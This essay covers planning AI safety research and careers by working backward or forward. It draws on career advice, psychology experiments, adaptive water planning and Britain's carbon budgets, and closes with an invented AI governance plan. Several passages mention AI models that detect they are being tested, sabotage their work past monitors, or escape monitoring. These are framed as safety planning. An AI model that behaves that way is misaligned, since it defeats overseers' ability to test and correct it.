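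## Planning AI safety research and careers backward or forward

Most people who work on AI safety can only decide what to do with their own next year or two. They use both backcasting and forward adaptive planning, but under other names. Backchaining means choosing the next step by reasoning back from a final goal, and forward-chaining means building on whatever is possible and promising now.

### Two ways to choose a project

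Suppose a software engineer wants AI to go well and asks what that requires. One requirement is that no AI takes power that nobody chose to give it. To prevent this, developers need to know beforehand whether a model would try to take such power. Their tests can mislead them because models may detect that they are being tested, as OpenAI's Astra often seemed to in the British simulations. The engineer decides that this problem matters most, and that test tasks a model can't distinguish from ordinary work would solve it.

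If the same engineer worked forward, they might start from a talent for finding faults in large programs. Last month the engineer wrote a small tool for reading the logs of AI agents, and colleagues used it more than expected. The engineer could improve the tool now, which could lead to contacts at an AI company and a better idea of how agents go wrong. The engineer doesn't have to know yet which of these will matter.

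*How to figure out your next career step*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that people working backward study how others reached the role they want, especially those who got there unusually fast, and look for an easy test that might rule the role out. It suggests that people working forward ask around for openings that may not last. 80,000 Hours recommends using both approaches and thinks people neglect working backward because most work forward by default. It also observes that successful careers often involved a lot of working forward. This is weak evidence that working forward helps, because if most people do it, most unsuccessful careers will have involved it too.

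80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends having a broad vision, consisting of a few problems and types of role, but spending most of the effort on finding the next step. One example is Megan Cansfield, who was studying in Beijing and wanted to advise on international agreements about AI. Working backward, she looked at common ways into government, such as think-tank internships and fellowships. She also realised that living in China might open less conventional routes, and got a job analysing Chinese social media for the US embassy. In 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Her goal gave her a reason to take the embassy job, but she found it by looking at the opportunities where she lived. However, 80,000 Hours chose this case to illustrate its own advice, and winning a fellowship is still far from shaping an international agreement.

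Holden Karnofsky, who proposed nearcasting, leans further towards working forward. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he advises people to build an aptitude, such as software engineering or communication, in any of a wide range of jobs, and then apply it wherever it is most needed. This makes sense for somebody who can't tell which AI problem will matter in five years, since people can usually find out much sooner whether they are good at something. But people who would rather not change jobs can also use this advice to justify staying, because almost any job builds some aptitude.

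### How likely a chain is to hold

The engineer's backward plan has at least five necessary steps:

1. The engineer builds tasks that models can't tell from real work.
2. The tasks reveal bad behaviour that existing tests miss.
3. They still work on the next generation of models.
4. Developers adopt them.
5. Somebody holds back a model that fails.

If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). If the project is worthless unless all five work, success has to be worth about six times as much as a result the engineer could be sure of getting.

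The same multiplication helps show which gap matters most. Suppose the last step has only a 20 per cent chance of success, because companies seldom give up a release. The plan's chance then falls to 4.8 per cent. Raising the last step by ten points, to 30 per cent, adds 2.4 points to the plan's chance, while raising any other step by ten points adds only 0.7. So the engineer should work on rules for what happens when a model fails a test, unless they could improve one of the other steps at least three and a half times as much. They might well be able to do that, so even a backchainer has to ask what they are good at, as a forward-chainer would.

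A chain of steps is more likely to succeed when several people work on it. If two people attempt every step by independent methods, each step has a 91 per cent chance of success and the whole chain has a 62 per cent chance. These figures depend on the methods being independent. If two sets of tasks were built from the same company's records, a model might recognise both as tests by the same signs.

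### Which step to try first

Backchaining produces a list of steps, but the engineer still has to decide where to begin. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warns against starting with the easiest step, which feels productive but is mostly wasted work if a later step turns out to be impossible. He recommends starting with the step that gives the most information per unit of time. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, then finished a project every four months on average, although he made other changes too.

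Suppose building the realistic tasks takes six months and works 90 per cent of the time. The engineer also needs a way to measure whether a model has noticed the test, which takes one month and works 40 per cent of the time. Starting with the tasks takes 6 + 0.9 × 1, or 6.9 months on average, because the engineer goes on to the measure 90 per cent of the time. Starting with the measure takes 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3.4 months on average, because the engineer can stop after one month 60 per cent of the time.

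The chance that both steps work is 36 per cent in either order. But an engineer who drops each failed project and starts a similar one would finish a project about every 19 months in the first order and every nine and a half months in the second.

With more steps, the engineer can divide each step's chance of failure by the time the step takes and start with the step that scores highest. Here the measure scores 0.6 per month and the tasks about 0.017. This rule assumes that the engineer finds out whether a step has failed only at the end of it. A different assumption can reverse the order of two close scores, so only large differences are worth acting on.

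Sometimes the order seems fixed, for instance if the engineer can try out the measure only on finished tasks. Steinhardt suggests looking for a quick way to learn whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. If the engineer could build a small sample of tasks in two weeks and try the measure on those, the average time would be 0.5 + 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3.9 months, plus a little time to repeat the measurement on the full set. 80,000 Hours applies the same idea to careers. It suggests that would-be biotech researchers find out how realistic their plan is by applying to graduate school, which takes weeks, before they commit years to a doctorate.

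### Experiments on the order of planning

Psychologists have tested whether planning backward makes people work harder. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) had students plan the steps to a goal either from first to last or from last to first. *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of the experiments. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school prepared for an imaginary job interview. In both experiments, the students who planned backward said they would put in more effort than those who planned forward.

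In other experiments, backward planners completed more of a seven-day study plan and got better results in a real exam than forward planners, although both groups had hoped for similar grades. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, the order of planning made no difference for relatively simple goals.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In a master's thesis, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) asked 104 people to order 19 activities for an imaginary company event. Forward and backward planners were almost equally motivated (p = 0.93). Backward planners found planning harder, rating its difficulty 4.8 out of 7 against 3.4 for forward planners. Ünlü reports that they were more confident and felt less time pressure, particularly when the event was six months away. A sample of this size could miss a modest effect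 on motivation, but probably not one as large as the design assumed.

*Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019), another master's thesis, comes closest to testing career planning. In three studies, undergraduates described the person they wanted to become and planned how to become that person. Backward planning sometimes raised motivation when the future they described was near, but not when it was far off. Boulton calls the findings "relatively inconsistent" and advises companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

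There is better evidence that backward planning makes people's time estimates more realistic. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran four experiments in which participants planned how to get ready for a date, write a paper or, in the last two, complete a project of their own. In all four, backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline than other participants did. In the last experiment, they also asked participants when they had actually finished. The table shows times in days before the deadline for the 125 people who had completed their projects.

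| How people planned | Expected to finish | Finished | Too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| In any order | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

The backward planners' average error was close to zero. They expected to finish about a day later than forward planners but finished about two thirds of a day earlier. The difference in finishing times may be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that backward planners get more done. The table also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished, and their estimates may well have been the most optimistic.

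Physics students also work backward, but experts often don't. In a 1980 article in *Science*, summarised by Hambrick (1998), Jill Larkin and colleagues compared how experts and novices solve physics problems. Suppose the problem is to find how long a car takes to cover 100 metres from rest if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A novice starts with an equation that contains the time, sees that it also requires the final speed, and then looks for an equation for the speed. An expert first uses the given numbers to calculate the final speed, 20 metres per second, and then uses that to find the time, 10 seconds.

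Experts can work forward because they recognise the type of problem, so their example doesn't show that beginners should do the same. *Expertise in Problem Solving*, a review of research on expertise, reports that novices respond to a problem's surface features and experts to its deep structure. The direction novices work in also varies by field. Trafton and Reiser, who studied people learning the programming language LISP, note that novices in LISP tend to reason forward from the input.

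These results apply only partly to research. A student preparing for an exam knows what passing means, can list most of the steps and gets a result within weeks. Writing up a paper for a conference deadline is similar, so a researcher could sensibly plan it backward. Choosing a problem in AI safety is different, because nobody has solved enough of these problems to recognise a good one the way a physicist recognises a problem about acceleration.

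*Exploit or Explore?* studies structural biology labs, which spent some of their effort learning which kinds of project gave good results. In simulations without this exploration, the labs produced much less and received far fewer citations. This supports trying several directions early, but AI safety researchers can't use citations to tell whether they are making AI safer.

### How each method goes wrong

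A researcher who plans forward can do good work for years without affecting anything. They might improve a benchmark, publish the result, get a better job and improve another benchmark, with each step a reasonable response to the last. To check for this, they can try to name someone who would act differently because of the result. For the log-reading tool, that might be a safety team that could catch more of its agents' mistakes. Without such a person, a project may still be worthwhile for a while if it teaches the researcher something.

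80,000 Hours sees a similar problem in people who take a prestigious job, such as consulting, to keep their options open. It says this can become an excuse for not thinking about what they want to do, and recommends testing particular careers instead.

Starting from the dangers of AI does not guarantee a useful plan either. A staff member at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spent more than 100 hours on strategy and tried several methods. Listing about five risks and how each might unfold led to some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of countermeasures, many of which conflicted. The result often resembled "muddle through doing generally good things".

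The BlueDot team then worked with five milestones, from technical control of AI to a world of abundance, and found that these gave a clearer direction. But the milestones overlapped, since a struggle over power could break out while developers were still agreeing on what to release. The team recommended sensible steps such as training people, building relationships and buying time, but a forward planner could have suggested most of these without any milestones.

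People who plan backward from a goal more often have a route to an outcome, but the problem they set out to solve may change while they work. Someone who set out in 2024 to help Anthropic decide when to pause would have lost the main use for that work in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. Quick tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons also became less useful once Anthropic's models passed them.

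In both cases the person would still know a lot about testing models. Backchainers can limit their losses by writing down at the start which belief a project depends on, such as "developers will pause if a model fails", and what news would make them stop. They may also need to check that belief more often than every 6 to 24 months, the interval 80,000 Hours suggests for career reviews. Kokotajlo's forecast of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, for example, moved by at least a year between August and November 2026.

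### When AI does more of the research

AI is automating some research tasks faster than others, which can change the order of steps and the choice of project. Suppose AI agents help the engineer build the realistic tasks, but the measure still takes a month and the chances of success stay the same.

| Time to build the tasks | Average if the tasks come first | Average if the measure comes first |
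|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Half a month | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 3 days | 1.0 months | 1.04 months |

Choosing the right order saves three and a half months when the building takes six months, but it hardly matters when the building takes three days. In that case, the engineer might as well build the tasks and see what happens. Help that speeds up building therefore favours working forward, at least on steps that are easy to undo.

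AI does less for the later steps. Even if it made the first three of the engineer's five steps certain to work, the plan would still have only a 49 per cent chance of success, because developers would have to adopt the tests and somebody would have to act on a bad result. A backchainer who expects AI to do most of the technical work should therefore look harder at those last two steps. AI may help with them too, for instance by drafting rules, but a company can still refuse to follow them.

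AI's growing role also weakens the case for developing some aptitudes. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so spending several years learning to write code quickly may not be worthwhile. METR's estimate of faster progress applies to well-specified tasks, which suggests that deciding what to test and noticing when a good score is meaningless may remain useful for longer.

Long preparation has become riskier. 80,000 Hours says that people most often build up skills and connections between the ages of 24 and 34 and then use them, though those with a short time horizon may start sooner. A 22-year-old who follows this timetable will start using them in 2038, which is 12 years before the expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence but 11 years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who takes both forecasts seriously could look for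 a job that is useful within a year and still teaches lasting skills, such as helping an outside evaluator check a company's safety tests.

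## How to combine a fixed goal with pathways that can be revised

Planners can combine the two methods in a hybrid plan, also called adaptive backcasting. They fix the goal, work back from it to find milestones, and revise the pathways as evidence arrives. Water planners have developed two versions of this, and Britain has run its climate policy in a similar way since 2008.

### Joining backcasting to adaptive management

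Adaptive managers can go through their cycle of acting, monitoring and revising many times without asking where it is taking them. In a 2012 paper reprinted by van der Voorn (2023), in *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*, van der Voorn, Pahl-Wostl and Quist proposed using a backcast to give the cycle a long-term direction. Their method has five steps:

1. Planners describe the problem and write several scenarios for conditions they can't control.
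2. The people affected agree on a vision of the future they want.
3. They turn the vision into goals.
4. They work back from the goals to a sequence of actions, and prefer one that would do well in several scenarios to the best one for a single scenario.
5. They monitor the results and revise the actions, or start the whole process again.

The case study was the Breede-Overberg region near Cape Town, whose water agency drew up a strategy in 2010. Its vision for 2030 was "Quality water for all forever". The agency wrote three scenarios, one in which people cooperated, one in which they pursued their own interests, and one in which their institutions collapsed. After consulting local people, it chose a middle course between developing the rivers and restoring them. Its goals included keeping most estuaries and wetlands close to their natural state. The law required a review after five years.

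Van der Voorn, Pahl-Wostl and Quist thought the agency's schedule left too little room for surprises. They recommended giving each action some slack, the time between its earliest and latest possible start. For example, if the agency could begin restoring a wetland in any year from 2012 to 2015 without delaying other work, it could deal with a flood first.

The agency had not used the five-step method. The researchers observed it from outside and compared its work with the five steps, so the case shows that an agency can plan in roughly this way, but not that doing so improves rivers. A minister had not yet approved the strategy when they wrote. The agency also lacked the data it would need to revise its plan. Its figures on water use were ten years old, and farmers had greatly expanded irrigation since then.

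### Checking small steps against large changes

The newer version starts from adaptive pathways, which show how to keep meeting today's objectives and so rarely suggest changing them. *Identifying transformative decisions* (ten Harmsen van der Beek, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) calls the method DAPP-Δ, where the delta stands for fundamental decisions, such as a change of land use.

Planners first work forward, looking for sequences of measures that would keep meeting the objectives as conditions change. They then imagine several future states and work back from each to the decisions it would require. Finally, they compare the two sets of pathways to find steps that help both and steps that conflict.

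Suppose a sluice that keeps a lake fresh for farmers needs replacing in 2040. A new one costs 400 million euros and lasts 80 years, and a planner working forward would probably build it. Another planner works back from a future in which the region farms shellfish and salt-tolerant crops, and finds that the sea must enter the lake by 2060, so the new sluice would be useless after a quarter of its life.

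Repairing the old sluice for 150 million euros would keep it working until 2060. If p is the chance that the region lets the sea in, repair costs 150 + 400 × (1 − p) million euros on average. This is less than the 400 million euros for a new sluice when p is above 37.5 per cent. The true threshold is lower, because repair also postpones most of the spending and a sluice built in 2060 would last longer. The planners don't have to decide in 2040 whether to let the sea in, but they need to recognise that replacing the sluice then might commit the region to keeping it out.

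Ten Harmsen van der Beek and colleagues tried the method on the south-west Netherlands, where sea-level rise and economic change will coincide with large investments in ageing infrastructure. They report that it identified decisions that a search for small improvements would miss and revealed the risk of maladaptation, meaning measures that leave a region worse off later. It also showed that planners have to consider several changes together, because they all affect what is worth building. The case only illustrated the method, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps governments make better decisions.

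Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026), in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, argue that adaptive plans in general should include an end state, because small improvements can strengthen the arrangements that a region will later need to replace. After workshops with the managers of 13 flood projects around the North Sea, Buijs, Boelens and colleagues also concluded, in *Adaptive planning for flood resilient areas*, that backcasting and adaptive pathways can complement each other. Their findings were preliminary, and they too concerned how to plan rather than what the plans achieved.

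### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain is a much larger example with a longer record. The *Climate Change Act 2008* originally required ministers to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. It also requires them to set a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions, for every five-year period and to keep the country within it. The independent Climate Change Committee advises ministers and reports to Parliament each year, most recently in *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

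The table shows the budgets in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, with other greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The figures for the first three budgets come from ClientEarth, a legal charity. The energy secretary proposed the seventh budget in June 2026 (Miliband, 2026), and Parliament has since passed it.

| Period | Budget | Change from the last budget | Result, or emissions under the current plan |
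|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | – | Met |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | −8% | Met |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | −9% | Met |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | −23% | 1,788 |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | −12% | 1,404 |
| 2033–37 | 965 | −44% | 963 |
| 2038–42 | 535 | −45% | No plan yet |

Planners who tighten a goal should also recalculate its milestones. In 2019 UK ministers raised the 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero, at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* gives "significant developments in scientific knowledge about climate change" as the reason. But the fourth and fifth budgets were still based on the old target, so the country could meet both and still fall behind on the way to net zero. The cap now drops by 44 per cent between the fifth period and the sixth, and the like-for-like drop is larger because only the later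 budgets include international flights and shipping.

### How much of the fall was due to policy

Emissions in 2025 were 50 per cent below their 1990 level, but the Act did not cause all of this fall. The recession in the first budget period and the pandemic in the third would have reduced emissions under any policy.

The evidence that policy reduced emissions is strongest in electricity, which accounts for 47 per cent of the cuts since 2008. Renewable power, much of it under government contracts, grew fast enough for the country to stop burning coal. Car emissions are 12 per cent lower than in 2019, although people drive almost as far, and the Climate Change Committee thinks electric vehicles explain about half of the difference. The law requires electric vehicles to make up a rising share of manufacturers' sales. But industrial emissions fell in 2025 largely because the Port Talbot steelworks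 had closed its blast furnaces, and high energy prices may explain the fall in emissions from buildings.

Policy probably caused much of the fall in electricity emissions and less of the fall elsewhere. The Act's own share is harder to estimate, because governments might have subsidised wind farms without it.

### What the adviser found in 2026

The Committee expects the country to meet the fourth budget easily and finds credible policies for the fifth. It is much less confident that Britain will meet its pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68 per cent by 2030, the first target that is consistent with net zero. The government's plan reaches 65 per cent by 2030 and 68 per cent in 2032. Credible plans cover 44 per cent of the cuts still needed for the pledge, and, as Carbon Brief notes, no plan covers another 17 per cent.

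The Committee tracks 31 indicators, which can reveal problems earlier than total emissions do. Fifteen are on track. For example, installers put about 52,000 heat pumps into existing homes in 2025, only 7 per cent more than the year before. The government expects about 250,000 a year by 2030, which would take growth of about 37 per cent a year. Heat pumps are still too rare to affect national emissions much, so ministers who looked only at the carbon budget could miss this slow growth for years.

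In the terms of adaptive planning, Britain has a goal, milestones and signposts, but hardly any triggers for changing course. The current plan gives figures only at five-year intervals, and only for a few technologies. The Climate Change Committee wants the government to publish yearly figures for each indicator and to list measures it could use if part of the plan fails. It also recommends cheap preparations that would make those measures quicker to introduce. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist, told a UK Parliament committee that the seventh carbon budget was a credible target, but that a credible path would depend on policies and investment.

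### What to fix and who may change it

Anyone designing a hybrid plan has to make the choices in this table, which British law settles more clearly than most plans do.

| Choice | Britain's answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Net zero by 2050 | A later Parliament could repeal the Act |
| What may change | Policies at any time, budgets within limits | Policies can weaken while the goal stays the same |
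| Who may change the goal | Ministers, if both Houses of Parliament agree | Ministers must ask for the Committee's advice but need not follow it |
| On what evidence | New climate science, or changes in European or international law or policy | Some changes in policy abroad are political choices, not evidence |
| What follows a missed milestone | Ministers publish proposals to make up the excess later | Proposals don't cut emissions by themselves |

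The rule on evidence is the most useful part to copy. Under *The target for 2050*, the opening part of the Act, ministers cannot change the target percentage because of high costs or public opposition. The official note on *Section 2* adds that ministers who change the target again can rely only on science that has appeared since the last change, so they can't reuse the same study.

Budgets are easier to alter, but only if the factors behind them have changed significantly, according to the note on *Section 21*. Ministers may never alter a budget after its period has ended, so they can't raise the limit to cover up a missed one. They can borrow up to 1 per cent of the next budget, which would be about 10 million tonnes from the sixth. The country has met every budget so far, so nobody knows how well the rules for a missed one would work.

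Budgets also depend on politics when ministers first set them. According to ECIU's *Analysis*, a think-tank briefing, ministers may set a budget above or below the level the Committee advises, and Parliament can reject the level they choose.

### Lowering the goal or keeping it too long

A government can weaken a goal without changing the final target. In Britain, ministers may carry the unused part of one carbon budget into the next, after taking the Climate Change Committee's advice. The current plan would leave 321 million tonnes of the fifth budget unused. If ministers carried all of this forward, the sixth budget would rise by a third, but the 2050 target would stay the same.

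Optimistic assumptions can do the same. The government's plan counts savings from social and technical trends, such as AI that helps people use energy more efficiently, but leaves out opposing trends, such as AI's own demand for electricity. Between 2031 and 2037, 17 per cent of the planned cuts come from engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air. Britain has not yet deployed this technology, and the plan does not explain how it would.

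Changes in measurement are harder to judge, so a plan should fix its accounting rules along with its goal. When statisticians revised the figures for Britain's past emissions, the country's plan went from just meeting its 2035 pledge to just missing it, although no policy had changed. The Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework* records that Scotland replaced its annual targets with five-year budgets in 2024. This is sensible because one cold winter can distort a yearly figure, but it also gives ministers longer before anyone can say they have failed.

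The opposite mistake is to keep a goal that is no longer reachable, as some modellers did with the 1.5°C limit. The Committee still thinks Britain can meet its 2030 pledge, but emissions would have to fall by 22.5 million tonnes a year, compared with 13.9 million in recent years. After two more years at the recent rate, the required cut would rise to about 28 million tonnes a year, twice that rate. Once a pledge like this becomes unrealistic, companies plan for the outcome they expect instead, and officials spend their time on a pathway that nobody will follow.

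Planners can reduce this risk by agreeing on a test in advance. For instance, if the required pace is more than twice the fastest the country has ever sustained, the adviser must say publicly whether the goal is still feasible. If it isn't, the government has to propose a new goal and a way to make up for the damage. The test should start a review rather than cancel the goal automatically, because a technology can grow much faster than planners expect, as solar power did.

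### An invented plan for advanced AI

The plan below is an illustration and not a proposal. Suppose several governments agree on three conditions that any acceptable outcome must meet:

- People can stop or correct any AI system in use.
- No company, government or AI system gains power that nobody lawfully gave it.
- Hospitals, banks and power grids keep working even when somebody misuses AI.

The governments choose as their deadline the day AI could replace a developer's whole research staff, because progress after that might be too fast for anyone to add safeguards. They define the deadline by a capability rather than a year because forecasts of the year keep changing. Then they work back from the deadline to decide what must be true before it.

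| Milestone | Signpost | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors catch AI systems that sabotage their own work | Acts of sabotage that testers plant and monitors miss | Any miss in 300 trials of a new model |
| Independent inspectors work at every large developer | Number of inspectors still needed, and estimated time to the deadline | Training them would take longer than the time left |
| Essential services repair software flaws before attackers can use them | Time they need to install repairs, and time before freely downloadable models match closed ones | Repairs take longer |

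A test with more trials passes fewer weak monitors but fails more good ones. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of sabotage would get through 100 trials without a miss 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but through 300 trials only 5 per cent of the time. A much better monitor that misses one act in 1,000 would fail the 300-trial test about 26 per cent of the time. The governments have to decide which error they would rather make.

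They also prepare two pathways. On the supervised pathway, developers keep building more capable models and hand research over to AI in stages. On the capped pathway, governments limit the size of new training runs and require human approval for research by AI, while people use existing models to improve the safeguards. The governments start on the supervised pathway and switch if any trigger occurs. They switch back once the failed safeguard passes tests by two separate teams.

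Suppose the monitors pass with one model but miss four acts of sabotage by the next. The governments impose the cap. Eight months later, an improved monitor passes both tests, and developers resume their work. The three conditions have stayed the same, but the deadline comes later than the developers had expected.

Governments can make this switch only if they already have a register of large computing clusters and the legal power to impose a cap. Comparing the pathways, as in DAPP-Δ, shows that inspectors and a register are useful on both. The comparison also shows a conflict, because a later cap would not cover models that people had already downloaded on the supervised pathway.

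A plan for AI needs a stricter rule for missed milestones than Britain uses for emissions. In Britain, a missed milestone only adds to later work, because a country that emits too much in one period can emit less in the next. But a country may be unable to make up for an AI system that has escaped its monitors, so the next step must not go ahead until the milestone is met.

The governments also decide who may revise the plan. An independent panel can tighten a trigger immediately. Loosening a trigger requires the panel's advice, new evidence about the danger (a rival's progress does not count), and six months in which testers publish results under both the old and new rules.

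### Where people would dispute it

The first condition leaves open whether human control should be permanent. It would be under Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, but in the AI Futures Project's scenario, people eventually hand control to AI systems they trust. The governments could allow a handover by some agreed procedure, but then supporters of permanent control might refuse to sign. China and the United States would also dispute the word "lawfully" in the second condition, because they have different ideas about what makes power legitimate.

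Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, would presumably start on the capped pathway. They could object that 300 planted acts of sabotage provide little evidence about a system that recognises tests or uses a method no tester has thought of. This objection is serious, and more trials of the same kind would not resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor might object to the cap itself, since it could leave the best models with a few companies. They might also put most of the money into the third milestone. People waiting for new medicines could fairly ask who represents their interests during the eight months.

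The hardest dispute would be over who has to switch. If one country's developers paused for eight months while rivals six months behind kept going, the rivals would overtake them. Unless the rivals are bound by the same triggers, a government might promise to pause for no more than four months. That plan would be weaker because the monitors might not be ready by then, and the government should acknowledge this weakness when it makes the promise.
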